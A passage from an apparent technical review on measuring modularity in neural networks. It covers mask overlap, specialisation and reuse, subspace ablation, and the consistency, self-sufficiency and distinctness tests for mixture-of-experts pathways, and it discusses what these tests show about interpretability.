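To test consistency, a researcher can measure how much the masks for each pair of tasks overlap within a run, then correlate these overlaps across runs, as with routes. Comparing masks weight by weight across runs doesn't work, because neurons, like equal-sized experts, are numbered arbitrarily. It also helps to search for the same task's mask twice in one network, because a difference between two tasks' masks means little if two searches for one task differ as much. Csordás and colleagues report that their search was stable in a preliminary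 check.

For distinctness, the researcher compares the masks of different tasks. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which studies of masks call intersection over union (IoU). If each mask keeps a random 25% of the weights, both keep 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of them and at least one keeps 43.75%. The expected IoU is 6.25 / 43.75 = 0.14. For masks that each keep a share p, it is p / (2 − p):

| Share of weights each mask keeps | Expected IoU of random masks |
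|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

An IoU of 0.30 is much more overlap than chance would produce between masks that keep 5% of the weights, but slightly less than chance between masks that keep half.

The IoU expected by chance also depends on how the kept weights are distributed across layers. Suppose a network has two layers of equal size, and two masks each keep a random half of the first layer and none of the second. Each mask keeps 25% of the network, but their expected IoU is 0.33, compared with 0.14 if each mask's weights were chosen at random from the whole network. Shuffling the masks within each layer gives the correct chance level.

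Masks of unequal size cause a different problem. In one network, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every weight that addition did, the IoU would be only 1 / 3.8 = 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 1 here. The chance level of this second measure is the share of all weights that the larger mask keeps.

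Overlap doesn't show how much the shared weights matter, so Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy. They apply the mask for one task and test the network on both tasks. If the two tasks use different subnetworks, accuracy should fall only on the other task.

### Specialisation and reuse

Csordás and colleagues asked whether a network uses different modules for very different functions, which they call specialisation, and whether it uses the same module each time it performs the same function, which they call reuse. These two properties together are close to the distinctness criterion that Cook and colleagues proposed five years later.

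To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle layers, which suggests some specialisation. With only one operation's mask applied, a feedforward network tended to perform that operation whichever one it was instructed to do. A recurrent network (an LSTM) tended to give invalid answers when instructed to do the other operation, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

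For reuse, the networks had to calculate two separate sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. One adding module could have served both. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, where guessing would give 1%:

| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All weights except that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

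The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. Whether two tasks shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the tasks were. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing is hard to learn because the same weights would have to both carry the numbers to the adding module and transform them. For the distinctness test, this means that two masks with no overlap may contain copies of the same calculation, so a network can have more distinct masks than distinct functions.

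The same study found a similar lack of reuse in language tasks. Networks that translated written commands into actions developed weights for particular combinations of commands, although the same rules governed the other combinations. The study also found weights in image classifiers that mattered for a single class, and removing them greatly reduced accuracy on that class.

Later results are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, who found that language and vision models often break tasks down into modular subnetworks. Liu and colleagues' own study found a great deal of sharing between tasks in networks trained by reinforcement learning to navigate to one of several targets, with an input that specified which one. In a simple grid world with four targets, about 97% of the weights that remained after masking were in all the masks, and 1.6% were specific to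 one task. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, the figures were 98% and 1.5%. Of the task-specific weights, 81% in the grid world and 85% in the vehicle simulation were connected to the input that specified the target.

This looks like a single pathway with a switch at the entrance. The sharing is well above chance, since four grid-world masks that each removed a random 13% of the weights would have about 58% in common. But masking removed only 13% of the weights in the grid world and 33% in the underwater simulation. A stronger penalty might have removed many of the shared weights and made the tasks look more distinct. The underwater network also performed poorly, and about equally, on every task, so it was a poor test for specialisation.

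Researchers sometimes look for modules in the wiring instead. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that in small networks whose wiring they controlled, structural modularity generally did not guarantee functional specialisation unless the structural separation was extreme. Specialisation was more likely when the network's resources were tightly limited, which raises the question of whether limiting connections alone would produce modules.

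### Sparsity and task-specific subnetworks

Shi and colleagues tested this by penalising the size of the weights during training, which drives many of them towards zero. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It took two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and calculated a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time, keeping the last seven bits of each result. They trained 30 networks at each penalty strength and found masks by ranking the weights.

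Without the penalty, the masks only partly preserved the rules they were selected for. With a moderate penalty, much smaller masks kept accuracy close to that of the full network. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced larger and less accurate subnetworks. Task-specific subnetworks also appeared in a small transformer and in networks trained on logical rules or images of digits.

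To measure specialisation, they calculated how each weight's importance is divided among the five rules. If pᵣ is the share for rule r, the weight's score is

(Σᵣ pᵣ² − 0.2) / 0.8.

A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally for two rules scores (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five scores 0. In the deepest hidden layer, the average score, weighted by importance, rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with it. It stayed comparatively low in the first layer, where the rules still shared weights.

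This score also needs a chance level, because it counts a weight's importance only for rules whose masks include that weight. If all weights were equally important, five random masks that each keep 25% of them would give an average of about 0.51. If each mask kept only 2%, the average would be about 0.95, because small masks rarely overlap. The penalty made the masks much smaller, which could explain part of the rise to 0.88. The best comparison would use random masks drawn only from the weights that remain after the penalty, since those masks would overlap more.

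The masks also reduced accuracy on the other rules, but some of this drop is automatic because each rule has its own seven outputs. A weight leading to the multiplication outputs cannot affect addition, so the mask for addition cuts off those outputs, whatever happens in the hidden layers. Masking only the hidden layers would be a fairer test. Shi and colleagues also used the same examples to rank the weights and test the masks, so the results show that the masks preserve performance on those examples, but not how well they generalise.

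Their last experiment provides better evidence that the subnetworks do separate jobs. The researchers calculated a(a + b) by passing a and the output of the addition subnetwork to the multiplication subnetwork. They also calculated it as a² + ab, using the subnetworks for squaring, multiplication and addition. Neither method involved retraining. At the two strongest penalties reported, both methods were at least as accurate on average as the full network.

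This shows that a researcher can reuse the subnetworks, but not that the full network reuses its addition and multiplication weights when it calculates a(a + b), which is what Csordás and colleagues mean by reuse.

### Modules spread across all the neurons

A mask can only keep or remove individual weights or whole neurons. A network could do two tasks separately and still use every neuron for both. Suppose one task needs a quantity a, the other needs b, and two neurons have activities a + b and a − b. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But half the sum of the two activities is a and half the difference is b, so a researcher can remove the combination that carries a and leave b unchanged.

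Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for modules of this kind. They treat the activity of a layer's neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a module as a subspace, a set of directions in that space. They define three levels of modularity:

- **Unit-level:** the two tasks use different neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** a rotation of the space separates the tasks, as in the example above.
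- **Linear:** separating the tasks requires stretching or skewing the space as well. If the activities are a and a + b, for instance, the directions that carry a and b are not at right angles, so no rotation separates them cleanly. Subtracting the first activity from the second does.

Each level includes the one before it. At every level, the search divides the space into a subspace for task A, a subspace for task B and a residual for everything else. It looks for subspaces from which a simple readout can produce each task's correct answers. The researchers then remove one subspace at every timestep while the network works on new trials.

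They look for a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology: removing subspace A should impair only task A, and removing subspace B should impair only task B. Their index is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if the result is negative. In one experiment, recurrent networks saw motion and colour together and had to report one of them. Average accuracy over ten networks was:

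| Removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The average intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the average unintended losses are 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger unintended loss from the smaller intended one gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. A perfect index would in principle be 1, but here it can hardly exceed 0.37, because each task has two possible answers and accuracy can fall only from 87% to about 50%. A value of 0.28 is therefore a fairly strong dissociation. It appeared only at the linear level, while individual neurons and rotations gave values near zero.

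The last row of the table is relevant to self-sufficiency. Removing the residual leaves both task subspaces in place, but the networks keep only about 60% of their accuracy above chance. The subspaces are selectively necessary, but the networks also need the rest of the space to reach full accuracy.

Another experiment used networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 cognitive tasks, similar to those of Cook and colleagues. The researchers compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function and others used tanh. Earlier researchers had found groups of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

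| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A rotation is enough to reveal a clear separation in the tanh network, but a researcher who looked only at neurons would conclude that the network is not modular. The small rise from orthogonal to linear is less informative, because the linear search starts from the rotation already found and keeps the best version it finds.

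### Whether a flexible search finds modules too easily

With 256 neurons, a rotation has 32,640 adjustable numbers and a general linear map has 65,536. A search over this many numbers might separate any two tasks, even if the network doesn't handle them separately. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check for this in the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps had an average index of 0.261.

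For each network, they tried 100 random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts as the learned map but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009. This control is fairly weak, because a small subspace chosen at random is unlikely to contain much that either task needs. They also repeated the search with shuffled answers, which gave an index of 0.010. The search is therefore unlikely to have merely fitted noise, but shuffled answers contain no real structure for it to find.

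The most useful control uses real tasks that share a computation. In the networks with 11 tasks, the researchers tried to separate comparing two stimuli from making the same comparison with a delay, and from a version in which the network also has to ignore irrelevant stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most 0.05, compared with 0.70 and 0.47 for the unrelated tasks. So the search doesn't separate every pair of tasks that a network can do.

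They also showed that information can be present along a direction without the network depending on it, which is why removing a subspace is necessary. A standard method found single directions that accounted for about 77% of the variation in the motion signal and about 76% in the colour signal, but removing these directions changed accuracy by less than half a point.

The motion and colour result still has one alternative explanation. The two signals enter the network through separate inputs, so the subspaces may partly reflect where the signals arrive rather than how the network processes them. This would fit Csordás and colleagues' finding that inputs and outputs largely determine which weights tasks share. Repeating the search in a network with random, frozen internal weights and a trained output layer could test this. If the index were just as high, learned processing would not be needed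 to explain the separation.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues say that content and style separate under ablation in vision models, as do grammar and meaning in language models. But they tested these models by retrieval, looking up the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence within each subspace and counting how many shared the relevant property. In Swin-Base, an image-recognition model, neighbours in the style subspace shared an image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 when the researchers only sorted the neurons into groups. It stayed close to 1 with shuffled labels.

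These results show that the information can be separated, but not that the model uses it separately. Stretching the space also changes which points are nearest neighbours, and some of the learned maps stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others. The rotation preserves distances, so its result is more reliable. Saha and colleagues note that they have not tested whether removing the content subspace stops the model from recognising objects while leaving it able to judge textures.

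## Reaching a verdict from the three tests

Because the tests may describe routes in different ways, a model could pass all three even if no single set of experts recurs across runs, works alone and serves one group of tasks. Cook and colleagues, for instance, use the routing weights differently in each test. The tests therefore need a common definition of a pathway.

### An order of work

1. Check that the models solve their tasks.
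2. Write down the definition of a pathway, the pass marks and the controls.
3. Run all three tests on the same models and tasks.
4. Report the scores as well as the verdicts.

The first step is to check accuracy, because a model's routing on a task it cannot do reveals little about how it would do that task. Researchers should set the rule for dropping tasks or runs before they look at the routing, and any task they drop has to be dropped from every run. Good accuracy is a precondition for the tests, but it can't show whether a model has pathways, since Ternovtsii and Bilak found almost no difference in performance between five routing variants.

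The pass marks depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to run part of a model on its own needs a strict mark for self-sufficiency and may not care about consistency. Trying the tests on a network whose pathways are known also helps. For example, GSNN's *Pathway latent factor regularization*, a software tutorial, uses a problem with four disconnected components, each with its own inputs and outputs, and adds a few false connections. If a network that really has four separate pathways fails a test, the test's pass mark is too strict or its measurements are too noisy.

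The tutorial trains one model with a penalty based on the true pathways and another with the same penalty but with pathway membership shuffled. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from having a penalty, not from the information about pathways. A similar control for expert dropout would remove experts at the same overall rate but regardless of their routing weights. If this made the model just as self-sufficient, targeting low-weight experts would be unnecessary.

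The removal test is a sensible first test because it needs only one model and shows whether the routing weights identify the experts that matter. Consistency takes the most compute to test because it requires more than one training run. If a language model has been trained only once, the report should list consistency as untested rather than failed.

Scores for each layer are also useful, because one verdict for the whole network can hide differences between layers. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, arithmetic goes mainly to the logic expert and social questions to the social expert, but the language expert is consistently active in the early layers. The training gave each expert its role, so agreement between runs would be partly by design.

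### Trade-offs in the Mixture-of-Pathways model

The preprint by Cook and colleagues gives these results for three configurations:

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy retained above chance | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.03 | Not reported | Clusters more even in size |
| Routing cost and scaling | 0.71 | 11% | Not reported |
| Mixture-of-Pathways | 0.51 | 86% | Largest cluster bigger than the baseline's |

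The preprint calls the models that scored 11% "our baseline models", but it also describes their routing as replicable, which fits only the models with the routing cost and its scaling. Because it's unclear which models the score belongs to, only the final model has a result in every column, and we can't tell whether dropout made its pathways more distinct or less.

Dropout greatly improves self-sufficiency but lowers both consistency and the intact model's accuracy. It is clearly worth using for someone who wants to use the pathways alone, because the model without dropout fails when the low-weight experts are blocked. Someone studying which arrangements the tasks favour might prefer the model without dropout.

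The researchers trained ten models at each of 11 dropout levels, from 0 to 1, and chose 0.8 based on the removal test. They report consistency only at 0 and 0.8. If the pass marks are 0.6 for consistency and 80% for retained accuracy, neither level passes both tests, but a level between them might. The existing models would be enough to measure consistency at every level, since ten models give 45 pairs to compare.

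### Comparing variants of the model

A third-party summary of the published paper by Cook and colleagues lists further variants that are not in the preprint. For each variant, it gives the correlation between a task's difficulty and its LPC after training, and the correlation between difficulty and the change in LPC over the first 1,000 training steps. A positive value for the second correlation means that harder tasks moved towards larger experts early in training.

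| Variant | Difficulty and final LPC | Difficulty and early change in LPC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.01 | −0.49 |
| Mixture-of-Pathways | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| No expert dropout | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Routing cost ten times stronger | −0.57 | −0.37 |
| Routing cost ten times weaker | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| No task embedding | 0.58 | 0.58 |

These correlations measure how closely the models resemble the brain, where hard tasks recruit additional regions, but they can't replace the three tests. For example, the model without dropout has about the same correlation between difficulty and final LPC as the full model, even though removing its low-weight experts ruins its performance.

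When the routing cost is ten times stronger, harder tasks use smaller experts. The model has probably failed to learn many of these tasks, which can happen when the cost is too strong. The weaker cost does about as well as the chosen one, and the differences between them could be due to chance, because with 82 tasks each correlation has a standard error of up to about 0.1.

The variant without a task embedding is harder to interpret. According to the summary, it is as accurate as the full model. It must still have had some information about which task to perform, because some tasks present the same kind of stimuli but require opposite rules. It may have received the raw list of 82 numbers instead of the compressed version. If so, the result doesn't show that pathways would form without task labels.

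The accuracies given earlier for the variants also come from this summary. They need to be checked against the paper, and they don't match the removal test well. For intact models without dropout, the summary's figure is about 8 points lower than the removal test's. For the full model, the two figures differ by only about 3 points. Different training runs or ways of averaging might explain this, but the summary gives no explanation. Dropout lowers accuracy in both sets of figures, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

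### What each pattern of results suggests

Each test can pass or fail, which gives eight patterns:

| Consistency | Self-sufficiency | Distinctness | Most likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Training reliably produces several usable pathways | Remove each pathway to see whether its tasks need it |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | One route does nearly everything | Add tasks that differ more |
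| Pass | Fail | Pass | The weights follow the tasks but miss experts that matter | Choose experts by contribution instead of weight |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Each model has pathways, but their arrangement is partly accidental | Compare how the runs group tasks, ignoring expert numbers |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The runs share a weak pattern, perhaps based on difficulty | Subtract the effect of difficulty and correlate again |
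| Fail | Pass | Fail | The model has spare capacity, and many sets of experts would do | Test random sets of equal size |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Routing differs between tasks for accidental reasons | Look for the same differences in new trials |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The experts don't form pathways, or the tests are too noisy | Run the tests on a network with known pathways |

The readings are valid only if the measurements suit the model. For example, a network with a single route can fail a correlation test even when all its runs agree, so a researcher should compare whole routes before recording a failure.

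### A worked audit

Suppose a researcher trains six small models on 24 tasks. Each model has two layers, and each layer has a skip connection, a small expert and a large expert. Eight of the tasks require an immediate response, eight require a delayed response, and eight require a decision between noisy stimuli. The models choose among ten answers, so chance accuracy is 10%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

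The researcher writes down these rules before training:

- A run counts only if its accuracy is at least 80% on every kind of task.
- A pathway contains the experts whose average weight reaches a cut-off, which the researcher will choose using run 1 and then test on the other runs.
- Consistency requires a mean correlation of at least 0.50 between the routing weights of different runs, after subtracting each expert's average.
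- Self-sufficiency requires each kind of task to retain at least 80% of its accuracy above chance.
- Distinctness requires at least two pathways that each retain less than half of the accuracy above chance on the other's tasks.

Run 6 reaches only 31% on the decision tasks, so it is excluded. The other five runs form ten pairs with a mean correlation of 0.64, which passes. Including run 6, whose correlation with the other runs averages 0.10, would lower the mean over all 15 pairs to (10 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.10) / 15 = 0.46, which fails. Because excluding one run can change the verdict, the researcher has to set the rule for excluding runs before computing the correlations. Consistency is a property of the training procedure, however, so the researcher should report both means and the fact that one run in six didn't learn its tasks.

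These are the average routing weights in run 1:

| Tasks | Layer 1: skip, small, large | Layer 2: skip, small, large |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.03 |
| Delay | 0.24, 0.73, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Decision | 0.04, 0.28, 0.68 | 0.22, 0.75, 0.03 |

A cut-off of 0.10 seems reasonable because Cook and colleagues' expert dropout never removes experts at or above this weight. A cut-off of 0.05 is more cautious but also reasonable. The accuracies in run 1 are:

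| Tasks | All experts | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Delay | 90% | 84% | 42% |
| Decision | 85% | 81% | 81% |

With a cut-off of 0.05, the delay tasks retain (84 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 93% of their accuracy above chance, and the model passes. With a cut-off of 0.10, they retain (42 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 40%, and the model fails. The lower cut-off also gives the immediate and delay tasks the same four experts, so the model has two different pathways instead of three.

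The disagreement comes from two experts, each with a weight of 0.07. Removing the small expert in layer 1 barely affects the immediate tasks, but removing the small expert in layer 2 ruins the delay tasks. Their weights are equal, so no cut-off can separate them. The researcher therefore adopts a new rule that keeps an expert with a weight between 0.05 and 0.10 only if removing it lowers accuracy by more than 5 points.

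Because run 1 suggested this rule, only the other runs can test it. Suppose that it selects the same experts in runs 2 to 5, with these average accuracies:

| Experts kept | Immediate | Delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| Three for immediate tasks | 93% | 16% | 12% |
| Four for delay tasks | 95% | 84% | 19% |
| Four for decision tasks | 41% | 22% | 80% |

Each kind of task retains at least 91% of its accuracy above chance with its own experts. The delay and decision pathways do badly on each other's tasks, so the model also passes the distinctness test. But the model does just as well on immediate tasks when it uses the experts for delay tasks, which include all three experts for immediate tasks, so it would be misleading to count the immediate and delay pathways as separate.

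As a control, the researcher tests the delay tasks with all 15 possible sets of four experts. Ranking first in one run is weak evidence for the delay pathway, since a random set would do so 1 time in 15, but chance is very unlikely to explain ranking first in all four runs.

Five of the six runs learned the tasks, and the models in the four runs used for testing had two clearly different pathways. One pathway serves decisions, and the other serves both immediate and delayed responses. One expert in the second pathway matters only for delayed responses. The report should include the failure at a cut-off of 0.10, because defining a pathway by that cut-off gives the opposite result.

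### One score or three

The single metric that Cook and colleagues hope for would make it easier to compare training methods, choose a dropout level or follow pathways as they form during training. But a model could get a middling score by being mediocre on all three tests or by failing just one badly, and these problems call for different remedies.

Suppose all three tests give scores from 0 to 1. One model scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for self-sufficiency and 0.10 for distinctness, while another scores 0.60 on each. The first model has the higher average, 0.67 to 0.60, even though it has hardly more than one pathway. Its lowest score, however, is 0.10, compared with 0.60 for the second model. The lowest score is the better summary because the definition requires all three properties.

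Judging a model by its lowest score works best if the researcher first divides each score by its pass mark. The lowest ratio is then at least 1 exactly when the model passes every test, whereas the average ratio can be at least 1 even when the model fails one. Dividing also helps because a correlation of 0.5 and a retained accuracy of 50% are not equally good results. But the ratios depend on the pass marks, so two researchers who set different marks can still rank the same models differently.

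Noise also affects the weakest score more than the average. If a model's true score is 0.60 on all three tests and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.10, the lowest of the three estimates will average about 0.52. Models measured with fewer trials or runs therefore tend to look worse than they are.

Alternatively, a single experiment can test for all three properties at once. The researcher finds the pathway for a group of tasks in one run, keeps only the corresponding experts in a second run, and measures accuracy on the same tasks. The score is the difference between this accuracy and the best accuracy with a pathway for a different group, divided by the intact model's accuracy above chance. The score will be low if the runs arrange their pathways differently, if the pathways can't work alone, or if one pathway serves every task.

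A version of this score computed within single runs, using the audit's averages, is (84 − 22) / (91 − 10) = 0.77 for the delay tasks, (80 − 19) / (86 − 10) = 0.80 for the decision tasks and (93 − 95) / (97 − 10) = −0.02 for the immediate tasks. The last value is correctly near zero, since the immediate tasks have no pathway that suits them better than all the others. Using pathways from another run would also test consistency, provided that the experts in the two runs correspond. A low score would not show which property was missing, so the researcher would still need the separate tests.

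## What the tests show about interpretability

A researcher who has found the pathway for a group of tasks knows which experts a model needs for them, but may still have no idea what those experts do. Statements about the workings of a network can concern three different things:

- **Location:** where a computation happens. For example, the delay tasks depend on the small expert in layer 2.
- **Purpose:** what the computation is for. The expert might remember the stimulus until the response.
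- **Mechanism:** how the computation works. Each stimulus might produce its own pattern of activity, which the expert's connections keep steady until fixation ends.

The three criteria mostly support claims about location. Self-sufficiency supports them most directly, because it shows that the chosen experts and the router are enough to perform the tasks. Consistency shows that the location depends on the tasks and the training method, not just on the starting weights. Distinctness also gives a clue about purpose, since tasks that share a pathway probably have some requirement in common. None of the criteria provides evidence about mechanism, because the tests don't examine the computation inside an expert.

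The clue about purpose is weak, because tasks that share one property usually share others. Delay tasks require memory, but they also last longer. If removing an expert lowers accuracy on delay tasks from 90% to 40%, the researcher could repeat the test on equally long trials in which the stimulus stays visible. If accuracy falls only to 88%, the expert probably supports memory. If it falls to 45%, trial length is the better explanation.

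To support a claim about mechanism, a researcher must intervene inside the expert. The researcher could run one trial with stimulus 3 and another with stimulus 9, then copy the expert's activity during the delay from the first trial into the second. If the expert stores the stimulus, the model should answer 3 in the second trial. A specific, predicted error is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, which almost any damage can cause. But this experiment only shows what the activity represents. A full account would also explain how the connections preserve it and how later layers use it.

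### Larger experts and harder tasks

Cook and colleagues propose that their pathways exist so that larger experts can help with harder tasks, much as the Multiple-Demand network does in the brain. Harder tasks have a higher LPC in the Mixture-of-Pathways model but not in the baseline. The researchers defined a task's difficulty as the median number of steps that five separate recurrent networks needed to reach 99% accuracy on it.

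Disabling the large experts in the Mixture-of-Pathways model harms performance on hard tasks much more than on simple ones. People with damage to the Multiple-Demand network show a similar pattern.

This is causal evidence that the hard tasks depend on the large experts, but the training method partly explains this dependence. Under the routing cost, any task that the small experts can handle tends to move to them, which leaves the hard tasks with the large ones. The cost doesn't specify which tasks are hard, though, so the match between the model's routes and a difficulty ranking from separate networks is a real finding.

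Expert dropout may explain why the model can still do the simple tasks without its large experts. The large experts have low routing weights on these tasks, so dropout often removed them during training, and the model was trained to do the tasks without them. The baseline was not trained this way, and it failed on all tasks without its large experts. It also seems to weight its experts more evenly, so disabling the large ones would remove more of each layer's output.

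Two further experiments would help. One is to disable the small experts instead. If performance again drops most on the hard tasks, those tasks may just be more sensitive to damage of any kind. The other is to train a model with the same routing cost for small and large experts. If the model still fails the hard tasks when the large experts are disabled, those tasks probably need the extra capacity.

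Changes during training raise a similar problem. The LPC of hard tasks first rose and then gradually fell, while the LPC of very simple tasks never rose. Cook and colleagues compare this to skills that animals need the cortex to learn but can later perform with simpler brain regions. But performance scaling encourages the same pattern, because it penalizes hard tasks only slightly for using large experts at first, then pushes them harder to leave those experts as the error falls.

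The baseline showed the opposite trend, with the hardest tasks gaining the least complexity early in training. Cook and colleagues attribute this to training that reduces the baseline's routing loss, but the baseline defined in their appendix has no such loss. Either the comparison used a different model or the explanation is wrong.

Even without these problems, saying that the large experts handle "hard tasks" would not fully explain their purpose. A task can be hard because it requires memory, because the stimuli are noisy or because the answer drifts. The large experts might help with only one of these difficulties, or they might just provide more neurons.

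### The argument from modularity to understanding

The case for modular networks as more interpretable networks depends on four premises:

1. Each pathway can do its tasks without the other experts.
2. Different tasks use different pathways, so a researcher can study a few experts at a time.
3. A researcher can understand a single pathway more easily than the whole network.
4. The behaviour of the network follows from the behaviour of its pathways and a simple rule for choosing among them.

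If all four premises hold, a researcher can explain the network piece by piece. Self-sufficiency supports the premise that pathways work alone, and distinctness supports the premise that tasks use different pathways. The other two premises need separate evidence. Consistency isn't required for understanding one model, but it lets researchers reuse some of their work on the next.

Dividing a network into independent pathways can greatly reduce the number of interactions to examine. A network of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs that might interact, but only 49,500 if it consists of ten independent groups of 100. The reduction is smaller when pathways share experts, and a complicated router can shift much of the difficulty to understanding how pathways are chosen. This could well happen with the large routers of Cook and colleagues.

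Suppose a translation system consists of ten billion-parameter networks, one for each language, and a switch that selects the right one. The system passes all three tests easily. Although it is obvious which network translates French, nobody can say how it does so, because that network is as opaque as any other of its size. The division is still useful, since an engineer can repair or remove French without affecting German. EMO's subject-specific subsets are a milder version of this case, because even a small subset contains more than a billion parameters.

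In the opposite case, researchers understand a network's algorithm even though its neurons do not form separate modules for separate tasks. A documented example is a small transformer that does modular addition: it adds two numbers, divides by a fixed number p (here 113) and outputs the remainder. "Modular" here refers to the arithmetic, not to modules. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the transformer's algorithm in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

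The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. If p were 10, each unit would be 36 degrees, so 7 + 5 would become 252 + 180 = 432 degrees. That is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which corresponds to the answer 2. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. It then combines the two numbers using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

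A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With a single value of k, the correct answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network uses several values of k, which widens the gap.

This network has only one task, so it can't meet the distinctness criterion. Its calculation also involves neurons throughout the network. But the researchers could still explain its mechanism, and they checked their explanation by removing the components for particular values of k. Removing the components for the values in the explanation ruined performance, while removing those for other values did not.

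A defender of the argument could reply that the network is still modular, because the calculation for each k is separate. This is similar to the idea that modules can be subspaces instead of groups of neurons. The reply has some force, but routing weights would not reveal these modules. The researchers found them by working out the mechanism, so the modules were not a shortcut to understanding the network.

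Passing the three tests is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a network, but modularity might still help on average. To find out, a researcher could train matched networks with and without modular pathways, give the same people or automated tools equal time to study each, and measure how well they predict the effects of new inputs and interventions.

### Networks trained to be modular

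Some work on modular training aims at interpretability. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trains networks by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long connections, then extracts modules and tries to characterise what they do. It builds on earlier studies in which such penalties produced clusters of neurons and made plots of the networks easier to interpret. A clear plot helps a researcher locate candidate modules, but finding out what they do and how they work still requires experiments.

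*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that noise during training, or an equivalent penalty, led networks to learn modular solutions to modular problems. With limited training data, these networks generalised to new kinds of input far better than fully connected ones. The paper presents more explainable networks as a prospect for future work. Good generalisation suggests that a network has learned the real structure of a problem, but researchers may still be unable to describe what it has learned.

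*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* provides stronger evidence about purpose, because its designers chose a function for each expert before training. They used 3,055 examples, mostly questions with step-by-step answers, and had GPT-4o assign each sentence to the language, logic, social or world-knowledge expert. They trained the experts on these assignments, then the router, and then the whole model on 939,000 general examples without assigning sentences to experts. The division of labour largely remained after this final stage.

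The designers tested whether each expert performed its intended function. On 1,000 short sentences, the router's preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with human ratings of how much each sentence concerned mental states. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly increased it. Removing the language expert reduced accuracy on every test. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended on different experts, but others depended on several at once.

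They also borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to locate functions in the brain, which compares responses to contrasting materials, such as sentences and lists of meaningless words. The test for demanding reasoning picked out the logic expert. The test for language pointed to the language expert in early layers but the world-knowledge expert in later ones. The test for reasoning about other minds was less successful at identifying the social expert, possibly because it had only ten pairs of examples.

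These checks could have failed, so they support the claim that the experts serve roughly their intended purposes. The labels are still broad. "Logic" covers mathematics, physics and formal reasoning, and GPT-4o's judgement defined the boundaries. How the experts work internally also remains unknown. Each began as a copy of the original model's complete blocks, including their attention layers, so the logic expert is no easier to interpret than the model it came from. The largest base model tested had 3 billion parameters.

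### Naming and steering single experts

Smaller experts are easier to examine. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied models with 8,192 single-neuron experts. Each expert responds to one direction in the model's internal activity and adds to another. To name an expert, they listed the ten words that its output makes most likely. They called one expert temporal because its list contained "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

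About 15% of the experts were clear specialists. Another 8% turned one kind of content into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% handled very common words and fragments of formatting. The remaining 65% had moderately mixed meanings, which conflicts with the paper's description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction", or designed to have one meaning each. The design gives each expert a single output direction, but one direction can favour many unrelated words.

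Ternovtsii and Bilak tested the names with four interventions:

| Intervention | Example of the effect |
|---|---|
| Silence the most active expert in a layer | After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the probability of "brain" fell from 15.6% to 3.9% |
| Steer the routing towards the temporal expert | The probability of temporal words rose by a median of 321% over 44 prompts |
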